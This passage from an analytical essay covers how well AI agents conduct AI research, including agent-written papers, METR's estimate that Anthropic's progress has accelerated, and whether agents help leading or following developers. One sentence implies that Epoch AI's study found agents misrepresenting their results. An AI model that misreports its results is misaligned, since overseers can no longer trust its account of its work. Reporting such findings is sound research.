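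The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In one case, an agent worked out that four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and fixed the problem. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The research was much worse, and the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents began with ideas similar to the original authors' but dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

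They also made poor use of criticism. An AI reviewer found many of the same faults as the human experts and rejected every draft, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. There were also only two papers. But the detailed criticisms, such as that the papers drew broad conclusions from a few failed tests, are hard to explain by bias alone. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results.

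### Tuning a recipe and finding a new one

Agents do best when they can adjust a working recipe and measure each change quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that recent public models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a large automated search of NanoGPT settings by the company Prime Intellect, which reported that its agents beat a human baseline.

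Leading developers already use agents for some of this work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's 81-page system card does not mention this work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Both companies have a commercial interest in making such claims.

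Finding a new recipe means choosing a promising idea, deciding what would count as evidence for it, and recognizing when to start again. The agents in both studies did all three badly. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their findings might not apply to incremental questions that need less creativity, and that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

Much incremental research falls between tuning and invention. AI21 Labs changed the number of layers and the vocabulary in GPT-3's recipe. An agent could probably do this today if it had the compute to test the options. Zhipu's researchers did something harder when they adapted the Muon optimizer to latent attention, because they had to work out why their first attempt gave poor results. An agent that abandons an idea after a failed experiment would probably have gone back to AdamW.

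In METR's data on human contestants, improvements imported from elsewhere took about two hours of work per 1% gain, while original ones took roughly eight times as long. These figures come from a language model's estimates and leave out the work of the people who first had the imported ideas. That omission is appropriate when measuring the work a follower must do, because others have already made the discovery.

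### Whether agents help followers more than leaders

One forecast is that cheap agents will help followers catch up. Followers can rent agents or run open-weight ones, and the agents can do much of the engineering that once required rare experience. The agents can also try a published method on many small models and adjust it until it works. Followers rely heavily on others' ideas, so they might gain more from agents than a leader that has to find new ideas.

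The evidence for this forecast is weaker than it appears. None of these experiments involved training across thousands of chips, where expertise mattered most in Cottier's case studies. Agents also save labour partly by using more compute. In METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost for most agents, although METR thinks a better set-up would reduce this. The two human contributors each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A follower with few chips might therefore save on salaries but be unable to run enough experiments.

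The opposite forecast is that leaders will pull further ahead, because they have more compute and can use better models before anyone else. If those models speed up their research, the next models will arrive sooner and may speed up the research again.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence for this forecast. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

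Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate rests mainly on this index. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at

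1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2

times its old pace.

METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't show that the company is increasing its lead over other developers. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. The drop might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted was also ambiguous.

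*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The failures in Epoch AI's test and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are a reason to doubt that extrapolation, unless newer models overcome them. If the extrapolation proved right, a few months' head start could become a very large lead.

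Even without compounding, the outcome depends on how much agents speed up the followers. Suppose a follower is five months behind when the leader accelerates to 1.9 times its old pace, and both then progress steadily for a year. The table measures the gap in capability in months of progress at the old pace:

| Follower's pace (old pace = 1) | Gap in capability after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
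| 1.0 | 15.8 | 8.3 months |
| 1.4 | 11.0 | 5.8 months |
| 1.9 | 5.0 | 2.6 months |

In the middle case, the lag hardly changes, but the capability gap more than doubles. If both developers speed up equally, the lag falls by almost half even though the follower closes none of the gap. A steady or shrinking lag is therefore poor evidence that agents are helping followers catch up.

The gap in ECI points is a better guide. Mozilla's figure for September 1 was below Epoch AI's average for early 2026, so the leaders' public models had not moved further ahead by then. But neither figure includes the unreleased models that leaders can use in their own research.
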